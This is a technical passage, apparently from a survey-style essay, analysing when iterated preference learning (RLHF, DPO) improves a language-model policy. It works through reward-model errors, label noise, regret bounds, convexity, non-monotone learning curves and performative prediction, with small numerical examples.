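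Bad luck in a small batch can produce such a score even if the labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The third response beats the first 12 per cent of the time and the second 27 per cent of the time. In about 7 per cent of batches of ten pairs, it is compared with a different response at least once and wins every such comparison. With fifty pairs, this happens in about 3 batches in 10,000. When it does happen, raising the third response's score always improves the fit, so the likelihood has no maximum, and the final score depends on when training stops or how strongly the fit penalises large scores.

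The damaged policy makes the mistake easier to detect, because about half of all pairs now compare the third response with another one, up from 18 per cent, and the third response loses about 85 per cent of those comparisons. Suppose the refitted reward model scores all three responses correctly. If the reference is still the initial policy, the next update brings expected reward to 0.74, the same value as without the mistake. If each iteration instead resets the reference to the latest policy, the third response starts the next update with its inflated share of 53 per cent. Expected reward then recovers to 0.61, and to 0.91 one iteration later, whereas three updates with the correct reward would have reached 0.96.

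With the fixed reference, the run therefore goes 0.40, −0.17, 0.74, which ends well but is not monotone.

### How wrong the reward can be

The effect of the update depends on the size of the reward model's error. The table shows expected reward after one update, starting from 0.40, for several scores the reward model might give the third response. In each case, the model scores the other two responses correctly.

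| Score of the third response | New $J$ with $\beta = 10$ | New $J$ with $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (correct) | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| 1.5 | 0.408 | 0.413 |
| 2 | 0.4005 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.38 | −0.17 |

If the reward model gives the worst response a score of 1.5, it ranks that response highest and gets two of the three pairs wrong. The update still raises expected reward because it shifts enough probability from the second response to the first. With $\beta = 1$, the update lowers expected reward only when the score exceeds about 1.54.

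So an update can improve the policy without an accurate learned reward, as long as the true reward and the weights have a positive covariance over the responses that the current policy actually gives. Errors on responses that it almost never gives do no immediate harm. With many prompts, $J$ can rise even if the covariance is negative on some of them, provided the gains on the others outweigh the losses.

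In the exact case, $\beta$ affected only the size of the gain. With a learned reward, it can also determine whether expected reward rises or falls, as the row for a score of 2 shows. When $\beta$ is large, the weights are almost linear in the scores, and the gain is roughly $\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_t}(r^*, \hat r)/\beta$. A small $\beta$ gives the highest score disproportionate weight, so one overrated response can outweigh everything the reward model gets right. With a score of 3, however, the update lowers expected reward for every $\beta$, however large.

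The condition also changes as the policy changes. If the reward model keeps scoring the third response at 1.5 and each iteration resets the reference, expected reward rises from 0.40 to 0.41 and then falls to 0.28. The first update doubled the third response's share to 20 per cent, so the same scoring error lowers expected reward more in the second update.

### Getting the order right

As the exact case showed, the guarantee holds if the learned reward ranks all responses correctly. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues call such a reward rank-preserving in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025). They prove that, with such a reward, the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem has a strictly higher expected true reward than the reference policy, provided the reference policy gives every response some probability and at least two responses differ in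 true reward.

For DPO, Nishimori and colleagues use a more general identity, in which any new policy's gain over the reference equals the covariance, under the reference, between the true reward and the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. If the ratio rises with the true reward, the policy improves. They describe rank preservation as equivalent to improvement, but they prove only that it implies improvement, and the score of 1.5 in the table is a counterexample to the converse.

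Their theorem, like Mroueh's, compares the new policy with the reference, not with the previous policy. Suppose the first learned reward has the right order but doubles every gap, with scores of 2, 0 and −2, and the second is exactly correct. Both resulting policies beat the reference, but expected reward rises from 0.40 under the reference to 0.90 after the first iteration, then falls to 0.74 after the second. Doubling the gaps had the same effect as halving $\beta$, and the more accurate reward model removed that effect, which made the policy worse.

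Nishimori and colleagues obtain the right ranking from comparisons by assuming that every possible pair of responses can occur in the data, that the better response in a pair wins more than half of the comparisons, and that the amount of data grows without limit. In language-model training, each of these assumptions holds for at most a tiny fraction of the possible responses.

### Labels that err

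Random labelling mistakes can weaken the update without reversing it. If labellers flip one label in five regardless of the responses, the first response's chance of beating the third drops from 88 to 73 per cent. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these labels gives a reward gap of about 1 instead of 2.

The usual logistic loss does suffer from such noise when data are limited. Nishimori and colleagues replace it with a symmetric loss, one for which $\ell(z) + \ell(-z)$ is a constant $K$. If $R$ is the average loss on correct labels and labellers flip a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them, the average loss on the flipped data is

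$$(1-\varepsilon)R + \varepsilon(K - R) = \varepsilon K + (1-2\varepsilon)R.$$

For any $\varepsilon$ below one half, the reward that minimises the loss on clean labels therefore also minimises it on noisy ones. In a test of this result on pairs of handwritten digits, the higher digit had the higher reward. A reward trained with the logistic loss ordered 90 per cent of test pairs correctly when no labels were flipped, but only 58 per cent when 40 per cent were flipped. At the same flip rate, a reward trained with the ramp loss, which is symmetric, ordered 71 per cent correctly.

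They also trained Llama-3.2 3B-Instruct on 20,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback. At the same noise level, the win rate against reference responses fell from 60.3 to 55.5 per cent with ordinary DPO, and from 63.3 to 60.7 per cent with a symmetric loss. Each run was a single round of offline training, and the comparison was with a fixed set of responses rather than the starting model, so the experiment measures robustness to noise and is only indirect evidence of whether an iteration improved the policy.

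Errors that depend on the responses are worse. Nishimori and colleagues mention an annotator who always favours GPT-4's answers over GPT-3.5's, whatever their quality. When GPT-3.5 has the better answer, this annotator's error rate is 100%, above the 50% that their theorem allows. More labels from the same annotator would only reinforce the wrong ranking in the reward model. They acknowledge that their noise doesn't depend on the particular responses, while real labellers err more often on pairs that are close in quality.

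### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still barely improve the policy. For a small update, the covariance splits into three factors:

$$J(\pi_{t+1}) - J(\pi_t) \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\;\mathrm{corr}(r^*, \hat r)\;\mathrm{sd}(r^*)\;\mathrm{sd}(\hat r),$$

all computed under the current policy. Accurate ranking tends to raise the correlation, but the gain also depends on how far apart the reward model puts the policy's responses. In the three-response example with $\beta = 1$, scores of 0.01, 0 and −0.01 are in perfect order and raise expected reward from 0.400 to only 0.404. The reward model that scored the worst response 1.5 did better, with 0.413.

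Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a version of this for policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO. With exact gradients and infinitely small training steps, the time needed to raise expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance of the learned reward to the power −1/3. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. Multiplying all scores by a constant can't fix every case, because a reward model may use most of its range on responses the policy almost never gives and score the rest almost equally.

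A proof for a simplified policy with one adjustable parameter per response shows that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes training arbitrarily slow, while some almost wholly inaccurate one makes it fast. The inaccurate one works by scoring a single good response far above everything else. Which of two reward models is better can also provably depend on the starting policy. This matters for an iterated run because every iteration starts from a different policy, so a reward model that separated the responses well in the first round may not do so in the third.

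In their main experiment, a reward model called ArmoRM served as the true reward. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model against five learned rewards, against ArmoRM itself, and against a compressed version of ArmoRM that kept every ranking but shrank the differences. The learned rewards ordered only 59 to 66 per cent of the policy's own response pairs correctly. Yet the compressed version raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate models did, and in the first couple of epochs, training on one learned reward worked better than training on ArmoRM directly. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94, which fits the three-factor formula. These correlations come from only a few reward models, one of them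 built to be accurate but have low variance, so the negative correlation with accuracy may not hold in general.

The reward model's accuracy mattered more as training went on. With a learned reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and could then decline. Among publicly available reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance and produced the largest rise in learned reward, but not in true reward, because its accuracy was low.

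### Too few samples

A flat reward makes the true gain from an iteration so small that sampling error can reverse it, though flatness alone doesn't make any iteration harmful. The identity holds for an average over all responses, but a real update uses a finite batch.

Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, work out how large the batch must be in a simpler setting. A checker marks answers automatically and without error, so nobody has to infer a reward from comparisons. A solution earns more the earlier it reaches the correct answer within a budget of $H$ tokens. With probability at least $1-\delta$, one update satisfies

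$$J(\pi_{t+1}) \ge J(\pi_t) + \sqrt{\kappa}\,\sigma - \frac{C H \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{c_0\, n}.$$

The second term on the right is the signal. It grows with $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the reward under the current policy, and with $\kappa$, which limits how far the update may move. The last term is the estimation error, which shrinks with the number of sampled solutions, $n$. Here $c_0$ is the chance that a sample beats the average by at least $\sqrt{\kappa}$ standard deviations, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, and $C$ is an unspecified constant. If

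$$n \ge \frac{2CH\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{\sqrt{\kappa}\,c_0\,\sigma},$$

the error is at most half the signal, and the policy improves by at least $\tfrac12\sqrt{\kappa}\,\sigma$.

Suppose the signal is 2 and the error is $2000/n$. With 2,000 samples, the theorem guarantees a gain of 1. With 1,000, it guarantees only that the policy won't get worse. With 500, the policy could get worse by as much as 2, though it may not, because the theorem gives only a lower bound. The formula shows how the required batch size grows, but practitioners can't use it to choose a batch size because $C$ is unknown.

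The required batch is large when the policy rarely solves a problem, because informative samples are scarce. It grows again once the policy solves problems easily. Wachi and colleagues define the relative budget as $H$ divided by the average number of tokens the policy needs to reach a correct answer. When this ratio is high, rewards are concentrated near the maximum and provide less signal, and the number of samples needed to guarantee improvement grows roughly as the square of the ratio. If solving times follow a gamma distribution, the ratio grows linearly over iterations, so late in a run, doubling the iteration number quadruples the required batch. Direct Nash Optimization also needs increasingly large batches late in a run.

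Their experiments test a weaker claim than this theorem. They trained separate models at different token budgets for a fixed number of steps and compared final accuracy, which rose sharply around a relative budget of 1 and levelled off beyond about 1.5. That supports the account of when training works, but they didn't check whether each update improved on the last. With preference data, the batches would presumably have to be larger still, because each comparison is noisy and shows only which of two responses won.

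### Stopping each iteration too early

An iteration can also make the policy worse when every label is correct. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* describes how this can happen in online DPO with three responses, ranked best, middle and worst. The first iteration trains the policy to prefer the best response to the middle one, but stops before the middle one has become rare. The policy therefore produces the middle response again, and the next iteration happens to pair it with the worst. The middle response is now the preferred one, so training pushes its probability back up.

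Suppose each of the three responses has its own logit, the number that the model exponentiates and normalises to get a probability, and each iteration raises the winner's logit by 1 and lowers the loser's by 1. Comparing the first response with the second raises expected reward from 0.40 to 0.78 and cuts the second response's probability from 40 to 9 per cent. If the next iteration compares the second response with the third, the second response's probability rises to 22 per cent and expected reward falls to 0.74.

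The label in that second iteration was correct, since the second response is better than the third. But the second response is worse than the policy's average, and its probability grew by the largest factor, so the covariance between true reward and $\pi_{t+1}/\pi_t$ was negative. In this small example, the second and third responses are drawn as a pair only about once in ninety draws. But for a language model that seldom writes an excellent answer, most pairs may consist of two mediocre ones.

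The paper suggests that the cycle can repeat indefinitely. With only three responses, it would eventually stop because the third loses probability each time, but a language model has almost unlimited inferior responses that can take the third's place. The paper proposes minimising the DPO loss further in every iteration. In its convergence proof, each iteration drives the loss to zero, which permanently removes the losing response, and after enough iterations only the optimal one remains. The proof also assumes that the two sampled responses always differ, which rules out the earlier case of a policy stuck at its starting point.

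When some labels or scores are wrong, training longer in each iteration also moves the policy further towards those errors. In the three-response example, a score of 2 for the worst response was harmless with a small update but harmful with a large one. Longer training stops cycling but can worsen overoptimisation, so the best stopping point depends on how reliable the comparisons are.

### What regret bounds leave open

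Some algorithms have guarantees even though they must learn the reward. They rely on optimism, which means they favour responses that might be good given how little the algorithm knows about them. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues, 2024) fits the reward to the comparisons but adds a bonus for reward functions under which the best policy would do well. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a response that appears $N$ times in the data a bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt{N+\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 4$, that expression is 0.5 for a new response and about 0.1 for one that has appeared a hundred times. Few long responses recur word for word, so a small network estimates the counts.

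Both papers assume that the true reward is a linear function of known features and that each iteration adds one comparison. They prove that total regret over $T$ iterations, measured on the KL-penalised objective, grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$ apart from logarithmic factors. Average regret per iteration therefore shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$. Larger batches tighten the bounds.

Like any bound on total regret, this one permits setbacks, and it permits large ones forever. Suppose the best achievable value is 1, and a run gets 0 at iterations 1, 4, 9, 16 and every later square number, and 1 at all the others:

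$$0,\;1,\;1,\;0,\;1,\;1,\;1,\;1,\;0,\;1,\;\dots$$

The total regret after $T$ iterations is the number of perfect squares up to $T$, which is never more than $\sqrt{T}$. The run repeatedly loses everything it has gained but still satisfies the bound at every iteration, because the bound requires failures to become rarer but not smaller.

Bai and colleagues also bound the shortfall of each individual policy, but these upper limits don't show which of two policies is better. For example, the limit could fall from 0.30 to 0.20 from one policy to the next while the actual shortfall rises from 0.05 to 0.15.

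Optimistic methods may even make the policy worse for a while in order to gather information. In the three-response example, the third response is rare at first, so an optimistic algorithm might raise its probability to collect data on its quality. The fall to −0.17 would then be a result of deliberate exploration. Mei and colleagues saw a mild form of this trade-off in small simulated problems with 10 or 50 possible responses. With a suitable bonus, their method had lower cumulative regret in the long run than fitting the reward without a bonus, but slightly higher regret during the first 100 iterations.

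The case for accepting that trade-off is that the loop corrects overrated responses more reliably than underrated ones. An overrated response becomes common, so labellers soon see it lose, while an underrated one becomes rarer. Had the third response been excellent but scored −3, a single update would have cut its share from 10 per cent to about 0.3 per cent, leaving few chances to discover the mistake. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that such misjudged behaviours can stay uncorrected for many rounds. Their method gives a larger bonus to pairs unlike those in past comparisons. Its guarantee bounds a sum of differences in win probability over all rounds, so it too allows the policy to get worse in individual rounds.

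The constants in these bounds can be very large. The constant in Mei and colleagues' theorem contains the factor $\exp(2C + C/\beta)$, where $C$ limits the size of the reward parameters. With $C = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is about 163,000. Even without the theorem's other factors, the run would need more than a billion iterations before the bound fell below the largest possible regret.

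## Can convexity explain why policies keep improving?

Policies often improve for several iterations in a row, even though the reward is learned and no theorem guarantees it. One possible explanation is that both halves of an iteration, fitting the reward and updating the policy, are convex problems, so training can't get stuck at a poor solution. This is a conjecture when applied to whole runs. Both problems are convex in a simple setting, but convexity applies to each iteration separately and doesn't imply that every iteration improves the policy.

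### The argument at its strongest

A function $f$ is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph:

$$f(\lambda u + (1-\lambda)v) \le \lambda f(u) + (1-\lambda) f(v) \quad \text{for } 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

Every local minimum of a convex function is a global minimum, so a method that keeps moving downhill can't get trapped in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. A concave function is a convex one turned upside down, so its local maxima are all global. If the function is strictly convex or concave, it has at most one optimum.

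For a pair in which the chosen response scores $\Delta$ more than the rejected one, the Bradley–Terry loss and its second derivative are

$$\ell(\Delta) = \log(1+e^{-\Delta}), \qquad \ell''(\Delta) = \sigma(\Delta)\,(1-\sigma(\Delta)) > 0.$$

The gap $\Delta$ is a difference of two reward values, so the loss is convex in those values. In a linear reward model, where the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response, the gap is linear in the weights, so the loss is convex in them too.

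In the KL-penalised objective for the policy update, expected learned reward is linear in the probabilities. The second derivative of the penalty term, $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, with respect to $\pi(y)$ is $-\beta/\pi(y)$, which is negative, so the objective is strictly concave and exponential reweighting gives its only maximum. Expected true reward is also linear in the probabilities, so it increases steadily along a straight line from one policy to a better one.

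Each iteration adds comparisons to the pool, which should bring the fitted reward closer to the true one. An exact update with the true reward and a reset reference never makes the policy worse, so an update with a nearly correct reward should rarely do so. Later iterations should therefore be the safest.

### Network weights

Training doesn't adjust probabilities directly. It changes the weights of a network, and the concavity doesn't survive the change of variables. With two responses, A and B, and a single logit $\theta$ such that $\pi(A) = \sigma(\theta)$, expected reward is

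$$J(\theta) = r^*(B) + \big(r^*(A) - r^*(B)\big)\,\sigma(\theta).$$

If A is the better response, expected reward is an S-shaped function of $\theta$, convex where $\theta$ is negative and concave where it is positive. The curve has no false optimum, but it is almost flat at both ends. Its slope is a quarter of the reward gap when A has a probability of one half, but only about one 22,000th of the gap when A appears once in 22,000 responses, so gradient ascent barely moves there.

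False optima can appear when responses share parameters. Suppose a policy has a single parameter $\theta$ that controls length, giving short, medium and long answers probabilities proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, 1 and $e^{\theta}$, and that their true rewards are 1, 0 and 2. At $\theta = -2$ the probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and expected reward is 0.90. Raising $\theta$ would first lower expected reward to 0.85, because medium answers become common before long ones do, and then bring it close to 2. Gradient ascent therefore lowers $\theta$ until the policy gives only short answers, for a reward of 1. With a KL penalty towards the starting policy and $\beta = 0.1$, training still ends at a false optimum, with a penalised value of about 0.99 when 1.59 is attainable.

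A reward model's loss can also be non-convex in its weights. If a score gap is the product $uv$ of two weights, as in the smallest possible two-layer network, the weights $(2, 2)$ and $(-2, -2)$ both give a gap of 4 and a loss of 0.02. Halfway between them, at $(0, 0)$, the loss is 0.69, but a convex function could be no higher than 0.02 there. The gradient at $(0, 0)$ is zero, so training that started there would never change the weights.

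Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, prove how far the convex picture extends. They assume linear rewards and log-linear policies, in which a response's log-probability is a weighted sum of features minus a normalising term. That term cancels when DPO subtracts one log-probability from another, so the DPO loss is also a form of logistic regression and convex in the policy's parameters. On one fixed dataset of $n$ comparisons, they show that after $t$ gradient steps the squared distance from the best fit is at most of order

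$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)^t \;\text{ for the reward model,} \qquad \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(1-\frac{\beta}{n}\Big)^t \;\text{ for DPO.}$$

Both bounds shrink exponentially, though slowly. With 10,000 comparisons and $\beta = 0.1$, the reward model's bound halves every 6,900 steps and DPO's every 69,000. The distance counts only directions in which the compared responses differ, so the result gives no information about responses unlike any in the dataset. The distance is also measured from the best fit to the data, which may differ from the true reward.

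Nika and colleagues prove that the penalised objective converges exponentially under the RLHF policy update with a modified gradient. The proof requires the feature vectors of all prompt–response pairs to be linearly independent, so there must be at least as many features as pairs. The length-controlled policy has three responses and one feature, so it fails this condition. Nika and colleagues argue that one can always construct suitable features for a given dataset, but the pairs include every possible response to each prompt, not just the sampled ones, and no language model has that many parameters. They also note that outside the log-linear class the DPO loss may lose the smoothness that their proof uses.

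The same policy can have a convex DPO loss and the false optimum from the length example, because the loss and expected reward are different functions of $\theta$. Reaching the minimum of the loss therefore isn't evidence that expected reward went up.

### Two solved problems and a changing dataset

Suppose the optimiser always succeeds, so that every iteration finds the exact best fit and the exact best policy. With the reference reset to $\pi_t$, the exact solution satisfies $\hat r = \beta\log(\pi_{t+1}/\pi_t)$ plus a constant. Averaging this under each policy and subtracting gives the rise in learned reward, and the change in true reward follows:

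$$J(\pi_{t+1}) - J(\pi_t) = \beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1}\|\pi_t) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\|\pi_{t+1})\big] - \big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{t+1}}[\hat r - r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[\hat r - r^*]\big).$$

The bracket with the two divergences is the gain from solving the concave problem, and it is never negative. The last bracket is the growth in overestimation, which is how much more the reward model overrates the new policy's responses than the old policy's. Concavity does not limit this growth. In the earlier example, where the reward model gave a bad response a score of +3, average overestimation grew by 1.73, which more than cancelled the 1.16 rise in learned reward.

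Whether overestimation disappears as comparisons accumulate, as a defender of the convexity argument could claim, depends on the preferences and the reward model. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model can represent the true reward, then with unlimited data the best fit is the same whichever policy supplied the responses, provided that policy gives every response some probability. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) note in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that this kind of invariance is fragile because it relies on Bradley–Terry preferences. It also fails if the reward model is too simple, even when preferences follow Bradley–Terry exactly.

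Suppose that short, medium and long answers have true rewards 0, 1 and 0, but the reward model can only score an answer as a slope $\omega$ times its length, coded as −1, 0 or 1. Each iteration collects unlimited comparisons from the latest policy, finds the unique slope that minimises the loss, and solves the KL-penalised problem exactly. The reference policy always gives each answer a probability of one third. The first comparisons come from a policy that gives short, medium and long answers probabilities of 0.19, 0.31 and 0.51.

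In those comparisons, long answers are compared with medium ones more often than short answers are, and usually lose, so the best slope is negative, −0.15. With $\beta = 0.1$, that slope makes 80 per cent of the next policy's answers short. Most of the losing answers are now short, so the slope rises to 0.49, and 99 per cent of the following policy's answers are long.

| Iteration | $J$, $\beta = 0.1$, latest data only | $J$, $\beta = 0.1$, all data pooled | $J$, $\beta = 1$, latest data only |
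|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.307 | 0.307 | 0.307 |
| 1 | 0.169 | 0.169 | 0.331 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.322 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.327 | 0.333 |

Every number in the table comes from a convex fit and a concave update, both solved exactly. With a small $\beta$ and only the latest data, the policy swings between the two bad extremes and gets worse each time. Pooling the data damps the swing, since comparisons from a long-winded policy and a terse one balance each other, but the first iteration still makes the policy worse. With $\beta = 1$, every iteration helps, up to the limit of one third that this reward model allows. Convexity is the same in all three columns, which differ in how strongly the policy reacts to the slope and how much old data the fit retains.

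More data can't fix a reward model that is too simple. In Nika and colleagues' analysis of RLHF, if the best linear reward is off by at most $\epsilon$ for every response, the bound on the policy's shortfall includes an extra $2\epsilon$ that doesn't shrink with more comparisons.

Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that maximises a policy's win rate against sampled responses, minus a KL penalty. They write each IPO step as a convex problem with a single closed-form solution. But when the learned policy supplies the next round's samples and reference, the sequence of solutions can oscillate or collapse for some settings. They find similar behaviour for DPO.

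### When more data raises the error

Even with a fixed source of data, more comparisons don't necessarily give a better fit. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) reports, partly from anecdotal experience, that most AI researchers expect a learner to improve with more data. Viering, Mey and Loog (2019), in *Open Problem*, asked when adding one training example improves performance on average over all the training sets one might have drawn.

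Loog, Viering and Mey (2019) prove in *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity* that more training data can make linear models worse on average, even when the loss is convex. For squared, absolute and hinge loss, and for any sample size, they construct a distribution on which adding one example increases the average test loss. The learner minimises the same loss used to measure performance, and the models are tiny compared with the data, so neither a mismatched objective nor ordinary overfitting explains the increase.

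One of their examples can be worked out by hand. A model predicts $hx$, and its loss is the absolute error. One data point in ten is $(x, y) = (1, 1)$, which $h = 1$ fits perfectly, and the rest are $(0.1, 1)$, which $h = 10$ fits perfectly. Over the whole distribution $h = 1$ is better, with an average loss of 0.81 against 0.90. An error in $h$ adds ten times as much loss on a rare point as on a common one, so the best fit to the training data is $h = 1$ whenever at least one point in eleven is rare. With eleven training points, one rare point is enough, and the chance of drawing at least one is 69 per cent. With twelve, two are needed, and the chance drops to 34 per cent. The expected loss therefore rises from 0.838 to 0.869. It rises again at the 23rd point and every eleven points after that.

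Loog and colleagues explain that this doesn't contradict the usual theorems, in which error bounds shrink as data grow, because those bounds, like regret bounds, are only upper limits. The failure isn't universal either. They prove that estimating the mean of a normal distribution with known covariance does get steadily better with more data. Penalizing large weights didn't reliably help, and in one of their experiments it made a monotone curve non-monotone.

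The logistic loss, which is the Bradley–Terry loss, isn't among the cases they proved, but the best empirical evidence for it is favourable. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) measured learning curves for some two dozen standard learners on 72 tabular datasets, with 25 repeats each. About 11 per cent of the curves got significantly worse somewhere as data increased, and 14 per cent were ill-behaved, meaning that they either got worse or had gains that didn't steadily diminish. For logistic regression the figure was 5.3 per cent, close to the 5 per cent that the test could produce by chance. For small neural networks it was 27.9 per cent, though standardising the inputs removed most of the problem. A reward model is a neural network trained with a logistic loss, so it is hard to say which figure is the better guide, and neither comes from preference data.

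One pattern in these curves, which Loog and colleagues call dipping, may matter more for preference learning. The error rate reaches its best value at some finite sample size, then gets worse and never recovers. Dipping depends on the model being unable to represent the truth and on training minimising something other than the measure of success. An imperfect reward model fitted to the Bradley–Terry loss and judged by $J$ meets both conditions. Yan and colleagues found dipping in 7 per cent of their curves.

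Later work shows that learners can be made monotone. *A universally consistent learning rule with a universally monotone error* (Pestov, 2022) constructs a rule that approaches the best possible error and whose expected error never rises with sample size, whatever the distribution. *Monotone Learning* (Bousquet, Daniely and colleagues, 2022) shows that every learnable class of predictors has a monotone learner. *Risk-Monotonicity in Statistical Learning* (Mhammedi, 2020) wraps an existing algorithm so that it replaces its current model only when the data show, with high confidence, that the new one has a lower expected loss. These guarantees come from the design of the learner, not from convexity. Mhammedi's also assumes that each model's expected loss stays the same, which he considers arguably the weakest assumption under which the question makes sense. That assumption fails in online preference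 learning, because each new policy changes which responses people compare and therefore the expected loss of every reward model.

### Retraining towards a stable point

The theory of performative prediction studies models that change their own data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and so charges the applicant more interest, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains, it fits the next model to outcomes the last one helped cause. A model is stable if it is the best fit to the data it produces, so retraining returns the same model.

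They prove that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point under three conditions. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some amount $\gamma > 0$ everywhere. It must also be smooth, so that its gradient changes by at most $L$ times any change in the parameters or the data. Finally, the data must not react too strongly: if the parameters move by some distance, the data distribution may move by at most $\varepsilon$ times that distance, with $\varepsilon < \gamma/L$. If $G$ stands for one round of retraining, then

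$$\|G(\theta) - G(\theta')\| \le \frac{\varepsilon L}{\gamma}\,\|\theta - \theta'\|.$$

With $\varepsilon L/\gamma = 0.5$, every round at least halves the distance to the stable point.

Ordinary convexity isn't enough to guarantee improvement. Perdomo and colleagues take the loss $y\theta$, with $\theta$ between −1 and 1 and an outcome $y = \varepsilon\theta$ that depends on the deployed model. If $\theta$ is positive, so is $y$, and retraining on that data gives $\theta = -1$. This makes $y$ negative, so the next round gives $\theta = 1$. Retraining alternates between the two extremes forever, for any $\varepsilon > 0$. They also give counterexamples for losses that aren't smooth and for data that depend too strongly on the deployed model.

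Retraining can also converge to a stable point without improving the model, as another example from Perdomo and colleagues shows. A model predicts the outcome of a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. With a base effect of 0.2 and a feedback strength of 0.2, one round of retraining turns the parameter $\theta$ into $0.2 + 0.2\,\theta$, which converges quickly to 0.25. But the parameter with the lowest squared error, after accounting for its effect on the coin, is 1/3. If retraining starts there, the error goes from 0.1833 to 0.1860 and 0.1872, then settles at 0.1875. Every round makes the model worse, even though the process converges in line with the theory. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal points are close together when $\varepsilon$ is small, provided the loss is strongly convex and doesn't change too abruptly with the data. In this example,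 the squared error ends up about 2 per cent above its minimum.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* applies the theory to preference learning. The reward model takes the place of the bank's predictor, and the data are the responses of a policy trained against it. A reward model would be stable if optimising a policy against it, collecting new comparisons and refitting it left it unchanged, so it would not be overoptimised. The paper argues that the reaction condition generally fails, because PPO can turn a small change in the reward model into a large change in the policy. The theory therefore does not guarantee fast convergence, though the paper suggests adjusting the procedure to come closer to meeting the conditions.

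How serious this is depends on the KL weight $\beta$. At the exact solution, raising one response's score by 0.001 multiplies its odds against any other response by $\exp(0.001/\beta)$. That is 1.01 for $\beta = 0.1$, but 22,000 for the value of 0.0001 used in the paper's experiments. Training may not reach the exact solution, but a larger $\beta$ makes the policy less sensitive to changes in score. In the length example, retraining on the latest data settles near a slope of zero only if $\beta$ is above about 0.31, which is why the run with $\beta = 1$ converged and the one with $\beta = 0.1$ did not.

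The paper lists strong convexity among the requirements but doesn't check it, and the plain Bradley–Terry loss doesn't have it. The loss is flat in the direction that raises every score equally, and its curvature shrinks as the gap between scores grows, from 0.25 at a gap of zero to 0.0025 at a gap of 6. Perdomo and colleagues suggest adding a quadratic penalty on the parameters, which restores strong convexity but slightly biases the fit. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) relaxes the requirement of convexity in the parameters by using a different condition on how the data change with the model. This could help with network weights, but the data must still not change too much in response to the model.

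Even if all the conditions held, the theorem would concern the reward model and not $J$. A reward model can be stable while the policy never produces the best response, because nobody compares that response with any other, so the next fit gets no data that would change it.

### What convexity does guarantee

If the reward model is linear and the policy can set each response's probability freely, fitting the reward model and optimising the policy are both convex problems, so the optimiser cannot get stuck at a local optimum that is worse than the global one. If expected reward falls even when both problems are solved exactly, the cause must be the comparisons, the limits of what the reward model can represent, or the choice of reference policy. Real networks lack this guarantee, although training them often works well.

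Convexity isn't necessary for improvement either. The covariance identity doesn't use it, and in theory, image generators improve when retrained on users' favourite pictures, even though no reward model is fitted.

Strong convexity is more useful, but as one assumption among several. It appears in a theorem on DPO with on-policy data, where the result also depends heavily on the quality of the samples. A strongly convex reward loss doesn't by itself prevent a loop from collapsing. Convexity gives no reason to expect the next batch of comparisons to correct the errors that matter to the next policy.

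## Does training on the policy's own responses make the next iteration better?

Repeated improvement may also come from the data rather than the optimiser. A better policy produces better responses, comparisons between those responses are more informative, and a policy fitted to those comparisons is better again. This process improves coverage, meaning how well the sampled responses represent those the target policy would give. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for DPO. The result is most useful for runs with a fixed reference policy, where exact reweighting alone gives no improvement after the first iteration.

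### Why a better policy collects better data

Suppose the starting policy gives the better of two responses 1 per cent of the time, and the target, the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem, gives it half the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the reward gap is 0.46, so labellers pick the better response in 61 per cent of comparisons. In a batch of 10,000 pairs from the starting policy, only about 198 contain both responses, and the rest compare a response with itself.

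With 198 useful comparisons, the estimated reward gap has a standard error of about 0.15. The policy's log-odds depend on the gap divided by $\beta$, so their standard error is ten times as large. Within one standard error, the new policy gives the better response between 19 and 81 per cent of the time. Even at the ends of that range, the next batch contains about 3,060 useful pairs. Those pairs narrow the range to 41 to 59 per cent, and the following batch narrows it to 43 to 57 per cent.

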